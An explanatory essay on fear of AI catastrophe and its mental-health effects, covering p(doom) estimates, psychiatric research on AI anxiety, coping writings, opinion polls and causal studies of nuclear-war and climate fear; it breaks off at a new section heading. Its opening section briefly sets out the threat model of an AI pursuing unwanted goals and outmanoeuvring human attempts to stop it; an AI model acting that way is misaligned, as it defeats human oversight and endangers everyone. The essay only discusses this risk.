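# Fear of AI catastrophe: its effects on mental health and the ethics of coping

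## What is the worry, and when does it become a mental health problem?

Fear of AI catastrophe is the fear that advanced artificial intelligence will kill everyone or permanently and drastically damage humanity's prospects. Either outcome would be an existential catastrophe, and the chance of one is an existential risk. A few years ago, mostly AI researchers and readers of a few internet forums had this fear. By the autumn of 2026, people were discussing it with therapists, and a newspaper advice column had addressed it. Many people who think the danger is real live comfortably with the thought. Others lose sleep over it or lose interest in plans that extend more than a few years ahead.

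### The argument and its two numbers

*Will AI end everything?*, a set of slides by Katja Grace from the research group AI Impacts, lays out the case for expecting a catastrophe in four steps: there will be very smart AI, it will have goals, the goals will be bad, and so the future will be bad. The argument doesn't require malice, only an AI that aims at something people don't want and is better at getting it than they are at stopping it. Researchers call the work of giving AI systems the goals their makers intend "alignment".

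In *AGI Ruin*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2022) adds two claims that make the outlook much worse. The first is that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities, will not stop at the human level. His example is AlphaZero, a program that surpassed everything people had learned about the board game Go after a day or so of playing against itself. The second is that the first really dangerous failure will be fatal, so engineers will not get to learn from it.

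Critics contest every step. AI systems may not pursue goals in the relevant sense, their goals may turn out good enough, or well-behaved systems may outnumber the others. For Grace, this last possibility depends on how much of the new thinking in the world will work towards bad futures and how much towards good ones.

People who follow this debate tend to make two estimates. Their timelines are their estimate of when AI will match or exceed human experts, and "short" timelines here means within about ten years. Their p(doom) is the probability they give to an existential catastrophe from AI. Someone may expect expert-level AI very soon and still think it will probably go well. People also mean different things by p(doom). Some count only extinction as doom, others include a future in which humans survive without power, and many never say by what date. The date matters a good deal to the person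 making the estimate, because a 20% chance of death at a constant rate is about 2.2% a year over ten years, but under 0.5% a year over fifty.

### Belief, worry, distress and disorder

A person can believe that an AI catastrophe is fairly likely without worrying about it. Suppose Joan, a bookkeeper, has read the arguments and puts the probability at 20%. If someone asks, she gives the figure as she might give the odds of a recession, then goes back to her accounts.

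Many people may be in this state. In an October 2025 YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults, 53% said it was somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. SmarterArticles' blog post *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports this figure and compares it with the roughly 300 people who joined a February 2026 march in London, which its organisers called the largest AI safety protest ever. The comparison is suggestive but rough, because answering a survey takes little effort and may not reflect a strong belief, and people who don't march may still lose sleep over AI.

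Suppose Joan now starts thinking about the subject on the bus and in the shower, and finds it hard to stop. Worry is this kind of repeated, hard-to-stop thinking about a possible future harm. It usually feels bad, but not necessarily very bad. Joan might keep returning to the problem, as some people do with a chess position, without being especially unhappy.

Distress is the unpleasant feeling itself. Joan has it if she feels dread at each new model announcement, or grief when her daughter talks about university. She can feel all this and still sleep, work and see her friends. Her distress may also be greater than the 20% chance of extinction alone would cause, because she also dislikes some of the futures in the other 80%, in which everyone survives but the skills and work she takes pride in no longer matter to anyone. She might therefore still be distressed if she learned that extinction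 was impossible.

Clinicians define a clinical disorder by its symptoms, how long they last and how much they impair the person. The American diagnostic manual's criteria for generalised anxiety disorder include excessive, hard-to-control worry about several matters, on most days for at least six months. They also include physical or mental symptoms, such as poor sleep or muscle tension, and marked distress or impairment. Joan might come to meet these criteria, but she might not if her worry never spread beyond AI, however miserable she was.

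Her probability has been 20% throughout, and we can't infer anything about her mental health from that number alone. People also don't have to go through the four conditions in order. Someone with a p(doom) of 1% can have a severe anxiety disorder that happens to focus on AI.

### What psychiatry has to say so far

The fullest psychiatric treatment of the subject is Jo (2026), in *Artificial intelligence anxiety*, a review by a psychiatrist at Yeungnam University in South Korea. "AI anxiety" is the research label for fear about AI of any kind, and Jo sorts it into five categories:

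- anxiety about competence and adaptation, the sense of being unable to learn the new tools or keep up with them;
- anxiety about losing a job or a role, which threatens a person's identity and self-worth as well as their income;
- distrust and loss of control, for instance over systems that watch people or make decisions nobody can explain;
- anxiety about identity and the boundary between humans and machines, which arises when AI seems to have feelings or judgement of its own;
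- existential and catastrophic anxiety about the future, including fear for human survival.

Only the last category is the fear of catastrophe, though Jo thinks the categories reinforce one another, so that distrust of today's systems can grow into fear for humanity. The paper is a narrative review, in which one author selects and interprets the literature. Jo proposes the categories for clinicians to try out and did not derive them from a study of patients.

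The mixture makes research on "AI anxiety" awkward to apply to someone like Joan. Jo describes the Artificial Intelligence Anxiety Scale, a questionnaire researchers often use, as covering learning, job displacement, blind spots about how people and AI systems depend on each other, and fear of humanlike AI. None of these is about extinction, so a translator who expects to lose her clients could score high without ever having thought about the end of the world.

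Jo's general definition, which traces AI anxiety to a lack of understanding of AI or of control over it, has a similar problem. Everyone who fears a catastrophe plausibly lacks control over AI, but not all of them lack understanding, since some build the systems.

Jo cautions that AI anxiety is not an established psychiatric diagnosis and that the evidence that it causes psychiatric symptoms is limited. Most studies question people only once and rely on self-reports, so they cannot show whether the fear came before the symptoms. One of the closer pieces of evidence, a survey of 217 Romanian adults, found a modest association between anxiety and stress from using AI technology, but that stress is different from fear of AI. Jo therefore prefers to treat AI anxiety as a source of stress that can trigger or worsen conditions to which a person is already vulnerable. That seems sensible, although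 the same findings could also mean that anxious people find AI more frightening.

Jo also asks clinicians to distinguish valid concern from fear that is persistently excessive and out of proportion to the actual threat. A clinician can assess a fear of unemployment by asking what the patient does for a living, but there is no agreed level of threat to compare a fear of extinction against. Evan Hubinger, who leads the alignment science team at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans at "more than ten per cent within the next decade", as SmarterArticles quotes him, while President Trump has called such fears a hoax. A therapist who tells Joan that a 20% estimate is a symptom takes a side in a dispute that psychiatric training does not equip anyone to settle.

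The effects of the fear are easier to assess. Jo lists falling performance at work, disturbed sleep, social withdrawal and suicidal thoughts, and also asks whether the person can still test ideas against reality. By these signs, Joan could be ill or well whether or not her estimate of the probability of catastrophe is defensible.

### From a forum post to the therapist's office

Writing about how to live with the fear increased sharply in April 2022. On April 1, Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published a post now known as "Death With Dignity" on LessWrong, a forum for discussing rationality and AI risk. He wrote that humanity would not solve alignment, and that people working on it should instead aim to help humanity die with slightly more dignity.

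In the post, Yudkowsky measured dignity by the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival, so each doubling of the odds earns one unit. Raising the odds from 1:1,000 to 2:1,000 counts as much as raising them from 1:1 to 2:1. This measure is psychologically useful because it gives someone with almost no hope a score they can still improve. The post ended by suggesting that readers who wanted an escape could treat it as an April Fool's joke, but its pessimism was sincere.

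Some readers replied that the post would make nobody happier or more useful, but at least one said it had finally persuaded them to work on alignment. AI labs had published striking new results in the same fortnight, and in *A Quick Guide to Confronting Doom*, Ruby (2022) described many people as newly alarmed. Ruby leaned towards Yudkowsky's view but told readers that there was no consensus, that they should form their own expectations, and that even people with the shortest timelines expected years, not weeks. Ruby wrote that each person would have to find their own way of living with a high p(doom), so long as it kept them in touch with reality. One layperson answered that this left them in "the worst of both worlds", because people on the forum seemed to be telling them that they were going to die, and they lacked the technical knowledge to judge whether this was right.

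Enough other essays followed within weeks for Scammell and DivineMango (2022) to compile an annotated list in *Mental Health and the Alignment Problem*. They published an enlarged edition in 2023, after what they called large leaps in AI capabilities. Their ideal was a kind of wellbeing that would hold even if the chance of solving alignment fell to zero. They also warned that conversations about the subject can worsen existing mental health conditions, and advised anyone in crisis to seek professional help. Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, kept working, and by 2024 it expected to prioritise policy and public communication over research (MIRI, 2024).

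The subject reached a mass audience in September 2026. On the 8th, Jacob Coxon, who said he had spent three years doing research at Anthropic and its rival OpenAI, announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The Associated Press reported his statements in an article that Fortune ran as *Gambling with our lives* (2026), and said his posts had reached more than 100 million people overnight. *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026) reports that he gave up his equity to leave, which counts against the suspicion that such warnings are advertising. His former colleague Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*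 (Stanciuc, 2026).

Who gave the warnings probably affected people's fear as much as what the warnings said. Nobody has lived through an AI catastrophe, so people have to learn this fear from others, and Jo had listed warnings from prominent experts among the things that can strengthen it. A week after the resignation, 63% of American adults in a POLITICO poll saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity. This may not be the rise in belief that SmarterArticles takes it for, because YouGov had asked a different question a year earlier, and "at least a moderate risk" is easier to agree to than "likely".

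*AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat* (Coleman, 2026) collected therapists' reports from that autumn. Candice Thompson, a therapist in Silicon Valley, said that fears about AI had become a regular part of her working day, even with clients outside the technology industry. These are the impressions of a few practitioners, one of whom works where AI companies cluster, and they do not show how common the problem is. Later in October, the Vermont newspaper *Seven Days* ran *Am I Being Alarmist About Artificial Intelligence?* (The Reverend, 2026), a column with advice on when to take a break from the news. It addressed the dread of AI replacing humans, which would not necessarily involve anyone dying. Popular coverage tends not to distinguish this fear from the fear that AI will kill people.

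### Ways of coping

People who fear AI catastrophe cope by acting on the problem, managing the feeling, or finding meaning despite it. Psychologists call these problem-focused, emotion-focused and meaning-focused coping. The essays of 2022 and 2023 contain all three.

*Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (Jeffrey Ladish, 2022) is an example of acting on the problem. Ladish found Yudkowsky's "death with dignity" framing depressing and took another from card games, where an "out" is a card that could still win a losing game. A player who looks for outs admits that the position is bad but keeps trying to win. Other examples of acting on the problem are joining a protest and changing career to work on AI safety.

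Managing the feeling does not change the problem that causes it. Valentine, one of the writers in Scammell and DivineMango's list, argues that a bodily state of emergency is a mistaken response to something that no action in the next few minutes will change, and urges frightened readers to calm the body first. Limiting AI news is also a way to manage the feeling, as are most of the treatments a therapist would offer.

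Finding meaning involves changing what counts as a life that has gone well. In the same list, Duncan Sabien suggests defining victory as having done one's best with what one had, which a later catastrophe cannot undo. At a gathering in the San Francisco Bay Area in December 2022, Clara Collier read from C. S. Lewis's essay on living under the threat of the atomic bomb. Lewis hopes that when the bomb comes, people will be "doing sensible and human things" such as teaching, bathing the children and playing tennis.

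In practice these overlap. Dignity, in Yudkowsky's sense, is a way of finding meaning in action, and someone may campaign mostly to feel less helpless.

Joan could also talk herself down from 20% to 2%. If she does so because she found a flaw in the argument, she has learned something and feels better as a result. But she may have dropped the argument because it hurt, making her estimate less accurate, and she may not be able to tell which happened. Is the belief harming her, or would she be just as anxious about something else without it? If the belief is harming her, may she accept comforting claims on less evidence than frightening ones? And what may a friend, a therapist or a stranger on a forum advise her to do or believe, when they do not know how large the danger is either?

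## Are people who fear AI catastrophe worse off than others?

People who fear AI catastrophe are probably slightly worse off on average, but the evidence is indirect. Researchers have measured depression and anxiety in people who are anxious about AI in general, and psychological strain in people who work on large global problems. Pollsters have asked thousands of Americans whether AI will destroy humanity. None of these surveys compares the mental health of people who expect a catastrophe with that of similar people who don't, so they don't show whether people with Joan's beliefs are typically worse off than others.

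### Anxiety about AI in general

*Translation and validation of the artificial intelligence anxiety scale in German* (Hajek, Zwar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 3,270 German adults online in January 2025. Participants rated their agreement with 21 statements about fear of AI on a scale from 1 to 7. They also filled in standard questionnaires on depressive symptoms, anxiety symptoms, life satisfaction and ikigai, a Japanese concept close to purpose in life. People with more AI anxiety did somewhat worse on all four.

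| Measure | Correlation with AI anxiety | Shared variance |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety symptoms | .34 | 12% |
| Depressive symptoms | .32 | 10% |
| Purpose in life (ikigai) | −.21 | 4% |
| Life satisfaction | −.16 | 3% |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that we could predict from the other. By this calculation, AI anxiety accounts for about 12% of the variation in anxiety symptoms. If the scores followed bell curves, about 61% of people with above-average AI anxiety would also have above-average anxiety symptoms, and about 55% would have below-average life satisfaction. Both figures would be 50% if AI anxiety were unrelated to these measures.

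The link with general anxiety is about as strong as the one for climate anxiety, for which Hajek and colleagues cite a correlation of .31. They also cite much higher correlations for fear of war (.64) and fear of the coronavirus pandemic (.76). Perhaps dangers that seem close go with more distress than distant ones. If so, someone who expects an AI catastrophe within five years might resemble people who fear war. The questionnaires could also explain the difference. A scale that asks whether a fear disturbs someone's sleep is almost certain to correlate with a general anxiety scale, because both measure symptoms of anxiety.

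Sex explains very little of the German result. Women scored about a quarter of a standard deviation higher than men on AI anxiety. If they also scored that much higher on anxiety symptoms, the sex difference alone would produce a correlation of less than .02 between the two. Other demographic traits may not add much, since Clearer Thinking, a website that runs psychological studies, found that demographics explained only 8% of the variation in people's concern about AI. A general tendency to be anxious could explain far more, which is one reason to doubt that the fear causes the symptoms.

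The questionnaire was a German version of the scale that Jo described, with 21 statements in the same four groups. None of them mentions extinction. Only one group, of four statements, covers misuse, unspecified problems and loss of control. The two closest to catastrophe are that AI could get out of control and malfunction, and that it could lead to robots acting on their own. An engineer who enjoys using AI but expects it to kill everyone could strongly agree with the four statements in that group, strongly disagree with the other 17, and score 45, well below the German average of 69.6.

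The fears tend to occur together, as scores for the four groups of statements correlated at between .57 and .86. The results are therefore some evidence that people who fear uncontrolled AI are a little more depressed and anxious than average. They are weaker evidence about people like the engineer, because the highest average scores came from groups such as divorced, retired and less educated people, whereas much of the writing on AI catastrophe comes from people who work with the technology.

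The sample also has limits. The survey company sent 28,886 invitations, and about 11% led to a completed questionnaire. The sample matched the German population on age, sex and region, but people who dislike new technology may avoid online panels, and Hajek and colleagues suspect that true levels of AI anxiety are higher. There is also no agreed score above which AI anxiety counts as a problem, so the share of participants with a problematic level is unknown.

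### Does AI make almost everyone afraid of death?

Alkhalifah, Bedaiwi and colleagues (2024) reported much more alarming numbers from Saudi Arabia in *Existential anxiety about artificial intelligence (AI)*. They surveyed 300 people in the second half of 2023 and reported that 96% feared death in the context of rapid advances in AI, 93% feared condemnation, and 92.7% were anxious about meaninglessness.

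Alkhalifah and colleagues used an existing questionnaire about existential anxiety, with 13 yes-or-no statements that don't mention AI, and added the words "In terms of recent Artificial intelligence development" before each. Two of the statements were about death. Most participants (90.3%) said yes to often thinking about death and feeling anxious as a result, and 61.7% said no to being prepared for death and therefore not anxious about it. The 96% figure is higher than either of these, so it seems to include everyone who gave an anxious answer to at least one of the two. If so, only 56% gave an anxious answer to both.

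Nobody answered the same statements without the added words, so it is impossible to tell how much of the fear had to do with AI. Much of it probably did not. Of the 300 participants, 143 said they were not aware of recent AI developments such as ChatGPT. All but 12 participants were counted as fearing death, so at least 131 of those 143 must have reported a fear of death "in terms of" developments they said they were unaware of.

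Some participants may also have misunderstood the statements, which were in English. About 82% said no to "I know life has meaning", which would be a startling result in any country. The sentence began with a phrase about AI, so it isn't clear what they were denying. The team recruited participants through social media without random sampling, and the article's text and tables give different numbers for how many had jobs. I would put almost no weight on the 96%.

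The team could easily have improved the study by giving half the participants the statements with the added words and the other half the statements without them, then comparing the answers. The study would still have missed the people who are worst affected, because the team excluded anyone who had ever been diagnosed with a mental disorder.

### Strain among people who work on the risks

Spencer Greenberg, the founder of Clearer Thinking, ran a survey that comes closer to covering people who fear AI catastrophe. He described it in 2026 on a podcast from 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives advice on doing good through one's career. His team surveyed people working on what he called high-impact causes. These included existential risk, but also animal welfare and building the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways to help others. Between about 60 and 110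 people answered each question, and most were between 25 and 45 years old.

Very few appeared to have generalised anxiety disorder or major depression, but most found the work at least somewhat difficult psychologically. Given a list of possible difficulties, the median respondent ticked six:

- 68% had trouble switching off from work;
- 60% had impostor syndrome, the fear of secretly not being good enough for one's position;
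- 59% had experienced burnout;
- 56% felt guilt;
- 54% felt anxiety or worry around their work;
- 29% felt depressed or hopeless;
- 22% feared death, either their own or other people's.

Just over half (52%) said that such problems at least moderately reduced their effectiveness, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving.

With so few respondents, chance could move the 68% by around ten percentage points in either direction. Self-selection could matter more. People who are struggling may be keener to answer a survey about psychological difficulties, which would raise the figures, but those who struggled most may already have left the field, which would lower them. Greenberg also reported the results for all the causes together, so the 22% who feared death may include people who work on factory farming and rarely think about AI.

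These results may not apply to Joan, because working on the problem may itself change how people feel. Some respondents said their anxiety had fallen once they started doing something about the problem. A couple complained that the question about how hard the work had been on their mental health didn't let them answer that it had helped. A bookkeeper with the same beliefs doesn't have the long hours of that work or the relief it can bring.

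Believing in the danger can be pleasant at first. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Greenberg, recalled feeling a high when she first became convinced that existential risks were real, because she had learned something important and had the chance to work on it. Therapists who treat people in the field told her that this was common, and that a chronic, low-grade state of emergency could follow. Greenberg thought the appeal came partly from having special knowledge about the fate of the world, and partly from the meaning and company that come with it. A survey that asks people to tick their difficulties will not measure these benefits.

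### The danger or the job?

The most common complaints in Greenberg's survey would be familiar to people in many demanding jobs. One reader therefore compared the results with figures for early-career academics, who also tend to be young, ambitious and prone to working long hours. With a chatbot's help, the reader collected the academic figures from the journal *Nature*'s international surveys of PhD students and of postdoctoral researchers (postdocs), an Australian study of 302 PhD students, and a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies.

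| Greenberg's respondents | Early-career academics |
|---|---|
| 68% had trouble switching off from work | 78% of PhD students ranked work–life balance among their top five concerns |
| 60% had impostor syndrome | 42% of Australian PhD students had frequent impostor thoughts |
| 54% felt anxiety or worry around their work | 17% of PhD students had clinically significant anxiety symptoms |
| 29% felt depressed or hopeless | 24% of PhD students had clinically significant depressive symptoms |
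| 45% had considered cutting back or leaving | 51% of postdocs had considered leaving because of work-related mental health concerns |

The two columns rarely measure the same thing. Ticking "anxiety or worry" on a list is much easier than meeting a clinical threshold, so the 54% and the 17% don't show that Greenberg's respondents were three times as anxious. The fairest comparison would use the clinical questionnaires from both groups. If "very few" of Greenberg's respondents had a likely disorder, they may have been in better mental health than PhD students.

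The reader concluded that AI safety may have recreated an ordinary high-pressure workplace, with long hours and competition for status, and that people in the field have a motive to overlook this because it is more flattering to blame their distress on the danger of AI than on a bad work culture. Another reader argued that if people in AI safety are just as strained as academics, the obvious explanation is the danger itself. Academia is notorious for poor pay, too many candidates and insecure jobs, whereas AI safety has plenty of money, so the strain must have a different cause.

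That reply depends on AI safety jobs being secure, and many are not. By one estimate, about 1,100 people worked full-time at AI safety organisations in 2025, while people who run training programmes in the field expected 2,000 to 2,500 research fellowship places in 2026. Many fellowships last only a few months, and then the fellow has to apply for something else.

I lean towards the ordinary explanation for most of the strain, because the difficulties most specific to catastrophe, hopelessness and fear of death, were the least common of those listed above. But the two explanations overlap. One respondent wrote that the need in the world is effectively unlimited, so no amount of work ever feels like enough. This person works long hours because the problem is so large. A fairer test would compare colleagues who do the same job but have very different estimates of the danger.

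### Belief in the general population

If expecting a catastrophe usually made people ill, many people would be ill. In a Yahoo/YouGov (2025) survey with a margin of error of about three points, 53% of respondents thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity. The technology site Android Central reported that, in the same survey, 63% thought it likely that humans would lose control of AI, and 60% thought it likely that AI would help to solve problems like cancer and climate change. At least 13% must therefore have thought it likely both that AI would help with such problems and that it would destroy humanity. These beliefs are consistent if the help comes first, but some respondents may simply have agreed to whatever sounded plausible.

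The proportion falls by half with a different question. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reported a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI. People may agree more readily with "destroy humanity" than with "go extinct", since "destroy" could also cover a world in which people survive but lose what makes them human.

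Only 6% of voters in Jain's study named AI as one of their two most important political issues, and a quarter of all voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but didn't name it. These figures imply that voters who expected extinction were barely more likely to name AI than everyone else, at about 7% compared with 5 or 6%.

The title goes too far in saying that these voters "don't care". Someone can be terrified of AI and still put the cost of food and housing first when asked about politics, especially if they doubt that politicians could do anything about AI. But if most of the 27% were badly distressed, we would expect a larger gap between the two groups.

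Percentages are higher when pollsters ask about concern. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of American adults were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. In YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, concern rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026 among liberals but stayed at about 45% among conservatives. When YouGov asked in another survey about "a technology" ending the human race, without naming AI, 41% were concerned.

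However, people who say they are "concerned" may mean that extinction would be terrible, that it is fairly likely, or that the thought of it upsets them. Only the last of these is distress. Joan could truthfully say that she was very concerned and still work on her accounts without feeling upset.

Survey questions about feelings mostly cover AI as a whole. YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 American citizens to choose any number of words to describe how they felt about advances in AI, and 54% chose "cautious" and 47% "concerned". In Britain, King's College London (2026) found that 41% of 2,000 people agreed that they were afraid of AI, 14% of them strongly. Some of these people will have been thinking of their jobs or fraud, and we can't tell from the answers whether the fear affects their sleep or work.

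### A convinced head and an unconvinced gut

Some people are probably calm because they don't really believe what they tell pollsters about AI catastrophe. That doesn't explain why some people who have based their careers on the belief that AI could be catastrophic also feel little distress.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith described himself as such a case in a 2023 essay. He first heard about AI risk in 2013, found the argument strong enough to take seriously, and went on to work at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group in Oxford. Yet the danger did not feel real to him. He could picture burning cities when he thought of nuclear war, but he had no such image for AI. He once asked someone at the institute how to imagine AI killing everyone, and the person suggested "whirling knives".

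Carlsmith met some people in the field who were frightened or depressed, and many who were not. As far as he could tell, most of the calm ones were not deliberately shielding themselves. They accepted the argument intellectually, but their gut feeling was still that life would go on as normal.

Carlsmith used to think that his lack of gut-level fear was an important reason to doubt the argument. He still thinks that people who notice a mismatch between their gut feeling and an argument should stop and wonder, but he now gives his gut feeling less weight, because people also feel calm about things that are certain. Most people know that they will die and feel very little about it until a doctor shows them a scan. The language models of 2023 surprised him at a gut level, although he had expected that sort of progress.

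If Carlsmith is right, distress depends on how vivid the danger is as well as how probable it seems. This would help explain why two people with the same p(doom) can feel very different, and why an impressive new model or a researcher's resignation can frighten someone who learns almost nothing from it. It would also mean someone who is calm now may not stay calm.

The same essay describes a rule that applies to beliefs but not to feelings. A consistent person's current estimate of a probability must equal the average of the estimates they expect to have later. If Joan puts the probability of catastrophe at 20%, she should give at most a 50% chance to ever reaching 40%, and at most a 25% chance to ever reaching 80%. If she thought a rise to 40% was more likely than that, her estimate should already be higher. But she can expect to be much more frightened in five years without being wrong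 about the probability now, because the danger will seem more real by then.

Carlsmith advises people to worry now as much as they would on seeing the more capable systems they already expect. Following this advice would make many of the people in Jain's poll more distressed without changing their beliefs. Whether that would be an improvement depends on the purpose of fear, which surveys can't establish.

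Pollsters could find out at little cost whether people who expect extinction have worse mental health than others. They would have to ask the same people how likely they think extinction is and by when, how often they think about it, and how they have been sleeping and feeling. Short screening questionnaires for depression and anxiety already exist. Detecting even a weak correlation of .1 takes about 780 people, fewer than half the number who answered the Yahoo/YouGov survey.

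## Does the fear cause the distress, or the distress the fear?

Each probably causes the other to some extent, but nobody has followed people who fear AI catastrophe for long enough to find out. The best evidence comes from studies of people who feared nuclear war or climate change. Finnish teenagers who often felt afraid of nuclear war were more likely to have poor mental health five years later. But in two large British studies, people's beliefs or concern about climate change predicted almost nothing about their later mental health.

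### Four explanations

Suppose Joan has slept badly since the spring, when she also first read the arguments about AI. She may be distressed because the arguments convinced her and she now lies awake thinking about what will happen to her daughter.

But distress can also make people more likely to hold grim beliefs. If Joan was already depressed, a forecast that everyone will die may have seemed more plausible to her than it would have a year earlier, and the arguments against it less plausible.

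A worry-prone temperament could cause both the fear and the distress. Psychologists call this neuroticism, a lasting tendency to feel anxious, sad or irritable. Someone high in neuroticism may sleep badly and also take alarming arguments seriously, even if the arguments don't affect their sleep.

Or Joan's job may be causing both her distress and her fear. If her firm has replaced half its bookkeepers with AI software, she works longer hours and also sees every day what AI can do. Working conditions could also produce the correlation in AI safety organisations, because people who expect a catastrophe go to work there and some of the jobs are stressful.

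| Explanation | What we would expect to see if it were the main one |
|---|---|
| Belief causes distress | People feel worse after an argument convinces them, and better after a good counterargument changes their minds |
| Distress makes grim beliefs more likely | Depressed people are more likely to become convinced later, and their estimates fall when treatment lifts their mood |
| Temperament causes both | Anxious children grow up to be both more distressed and more pessimistic about AI, but a change in one person's estimate doesn't lead to a change in their mood |
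| Working conditions cause distress | Colleagues in the same job are equally strained whatever their p(doom), and they recover after leaving even if they still expect a catastrophe |

More than one of these could be true of Joan. Low mood might make an argument more convincing, and the argument might then lower her mood further. The answer matters in practice, because if depression came first, treating it should help her even if nobody mentions AI.

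A survey that questions people once can't separate the four explanations, since they all predict that believers will be more distressed on average. Questioning the same people twice is better, but an anxious temperament might still lead someone to report the belief the first time and the distress the second. With three or more rounds, researchers can compare each person with their own average. If Joan tends to feel worse than usual after her estimate has been higher than usual, her temperament can't be the reason, because it was the same throughout.

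### Fear of nuclear war

About 1,500 Finnish pupils filled in a questionnaire in class during the six weeks before the Gulf War began in January 1991. They reported, among other things, how often they had feared nuclear war in the previous four weeks. In *Fear of nuclear war increases the risk of common mental disorders*, Poikolainen, Aalto-Setälä and colleagues (2004) analysed data from 626 of the pupils who answered again in 1995, excluding those who had used mental health services by the end of 1991. The pupils were nearly 17 on average at the start.

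The follow-up used a screening questionnaire about recent strain, low mood and poor sleep. Among those who had never feared nuclear war, 24% had scores suggesting a common mental disorder such as anxiety or depression, compared with 32% of those who had feared it less than once a week and 42% of those who had feared it at least weekly.

After adjustment for other risk factors, weekly fear was still associated with about twice the odds of a high score (odds ratio 2.01, 95% confidence interval 1.26 to 3.21). Here, doubling the odds would raise a risk of 24% to about 39%, which is a large increase but less than double.

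The fear came before the symptoms, and adjusting for temperament and other factors only reduced the odds ratio from 2.27 to 2.01. Both findings are evidence that the fear does harm. But a general tendency to be anxious predicted later problems much more strongly, with an odds ratio of 4.48 between the most and least anxious groups. A single questionnaire measures this tendency imperfectly, so temperament could still explain some of the fear's apparent effect. The analysis also didn't adjust for an earlier score on the screening questionnaire.

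The timing is also odd if the fear caused the harm. By 1995 the Soviet Union no longer existed, and most of these young people were probably thinking much less about nuclear war. Either the fear had a lasting effect or it was an early sign of an existing vulnerability. Poikolainen and colleagues leave both possibilities open.

The question also measured the pupils' fear of war, not how likely they thought it was, so the result applies to people who are often frightened of AI and is little evidence about someone who calmly gives a 20% chance of catastrophe. Teenagers may differ from the adults who do most of the writing about AI risk. The fear of AI may not fade as the fear of nuclear war did in the early 1990s, because companies keep releasing more capable systems.

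A larger German survey suggests that a fear need not be about the end of civilisation to be linked to depression. In *Fear of war and mental health in Germany*, Hajek, Kretzler and König (2022) questioned 3,091 adults a few weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine. Fear of nuclear war was associated with higher odds of probable depression (an odds ratio of 1.22), and so was fear of conventional war (1.25). They questioned people only once, so the survey can't show whether the fear or the depression came first.

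### Concern about climate change

Researchers have studied climate anxiety much more than fear of AI catastrophe. A 2026 scoping review, *Climate change-related anxiety and worry in children, adolescents, and young adults*, found 25 studies that linked such feelings to poorer mental health. Most studies on the subject have surveyed people only once, but a few have followed them over time.

The largest study, *Disentangling Climate Worry and Psychological Distress* (Helminen, Jokela and Elovainio, 2026), used data on 34,318 people in the United Kingdom. Participants answered questions about climate change and 12 symptoms of distress in 2012–2014, and again about six years later. They said whether their own actions contributed to climate change, whether it was too late to do anything about it, and whether it would affect people in the UK within 30 years.

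Earlier beliefs explained less than 0.1% of the variation in each later symptom, while earlier symptoms explained between 0.1% and 0.5% of the variation in each later belief. The strongest link was that people who felt worthless were more likely to say six years later that it was too late to stop climate change. Even there, a difference of one standard deviation in feeling worthless predicted a difference of only 0.066 standard deviations in the belief.

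People who felt worthless were also slightly *less* likely to say later that climate change would affect the UK. So low mood predicted hopelessness about climate change, but not a stronger belief that it was a problem. If the same is true of AI, a depressed person may be drawn more to the claim that nobody can solve alignment than to the claim that AI is dangerous.

People who thought it was too late reported slightly less strain later on, perhaps because they felt less pressure to do anything. Among those who thought that politicians listened to people like them, climate beliefs predicted slightly worse scores on nine of the 12 symptoms. Among those who thought politicians didn't listen, only the belief that it was too late predicted anything, and it predicted feeling a little better. Helminen and colleagues didn't test whether this difference between the groups could be due to chance, but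 it is a reason to doubt that people who believe they can do something about a danger always suffer less from it.

With only two rounds of questions, the study can't rule out temperament as the cause of these small links. The rounds were also six years apart, so the study would miss any distress that lasted only a few months.

*Does concern regarding climate change impact subsequent mental health?* (Major-Smith, Halstead and Major-Smith, 2025) covers a shorter period. Its 5,146 participants, from the Bristol area, were about 30 when they said how concerned they were about climate change. One to two years later, they answered standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety and wellbeing. After the researchers adjusted for earlier mental health, neuroticism and other factors, concern had no clear effect on any of the three.

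The study may have missed an effect smaller than about a quarter of a standard deviation, or 1.5 points on its 30-point depression scale. Many participants also skipped some questions, so the team estimated the missing answers statistically.

Even before any adjustment, people who were very concerned about climate change scored only 0.3 points higher on depression than those who were unconcerned. If concern had been as closely related to depression as AI anxiety was in the 2025 German survey, the gap would have been about five points. I suspect much of this difference arises because one study measured concern and the other measured anxiety. Major-Smith and colleagues warn that their result may not apply to people with severe climate anxiety.

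Other studies point in both directions. In *Association of youth climate worry with current and past mental health symptoms*, Vergunst, Prentice and colleagues (2023) followed 1,325 Canadians from birth and compared their mental health at 15 and 17 with their worry about climate change at 23. Those who had been anxious as teenagers worried more, as Helminen and colleagues report. This fits the view that distress leads to worry about the world, but it could equally reflect a lasting anxious temperament.

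In New Zealand, however, people who were more concerned about climate change became more distressed over the following year, according to *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*. The article also describes a study of 11 European countries in which worry about climate change was associated with a higher risk of anxiety. Major-Smith and colleagues describe this association as small, with little sign of it in Britain, and say that worry had little relationship with depression or poor sleep.

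These results probably apply best to the many people who tell pollsters they are concerned about AI but whose daily lives are not disrupted by it. They apply less well to someone who expects AI to kill them within five years, because few people expect climate change to kill everyone, and most expect its effects to be spread over decades.

### Evidence about AI itself

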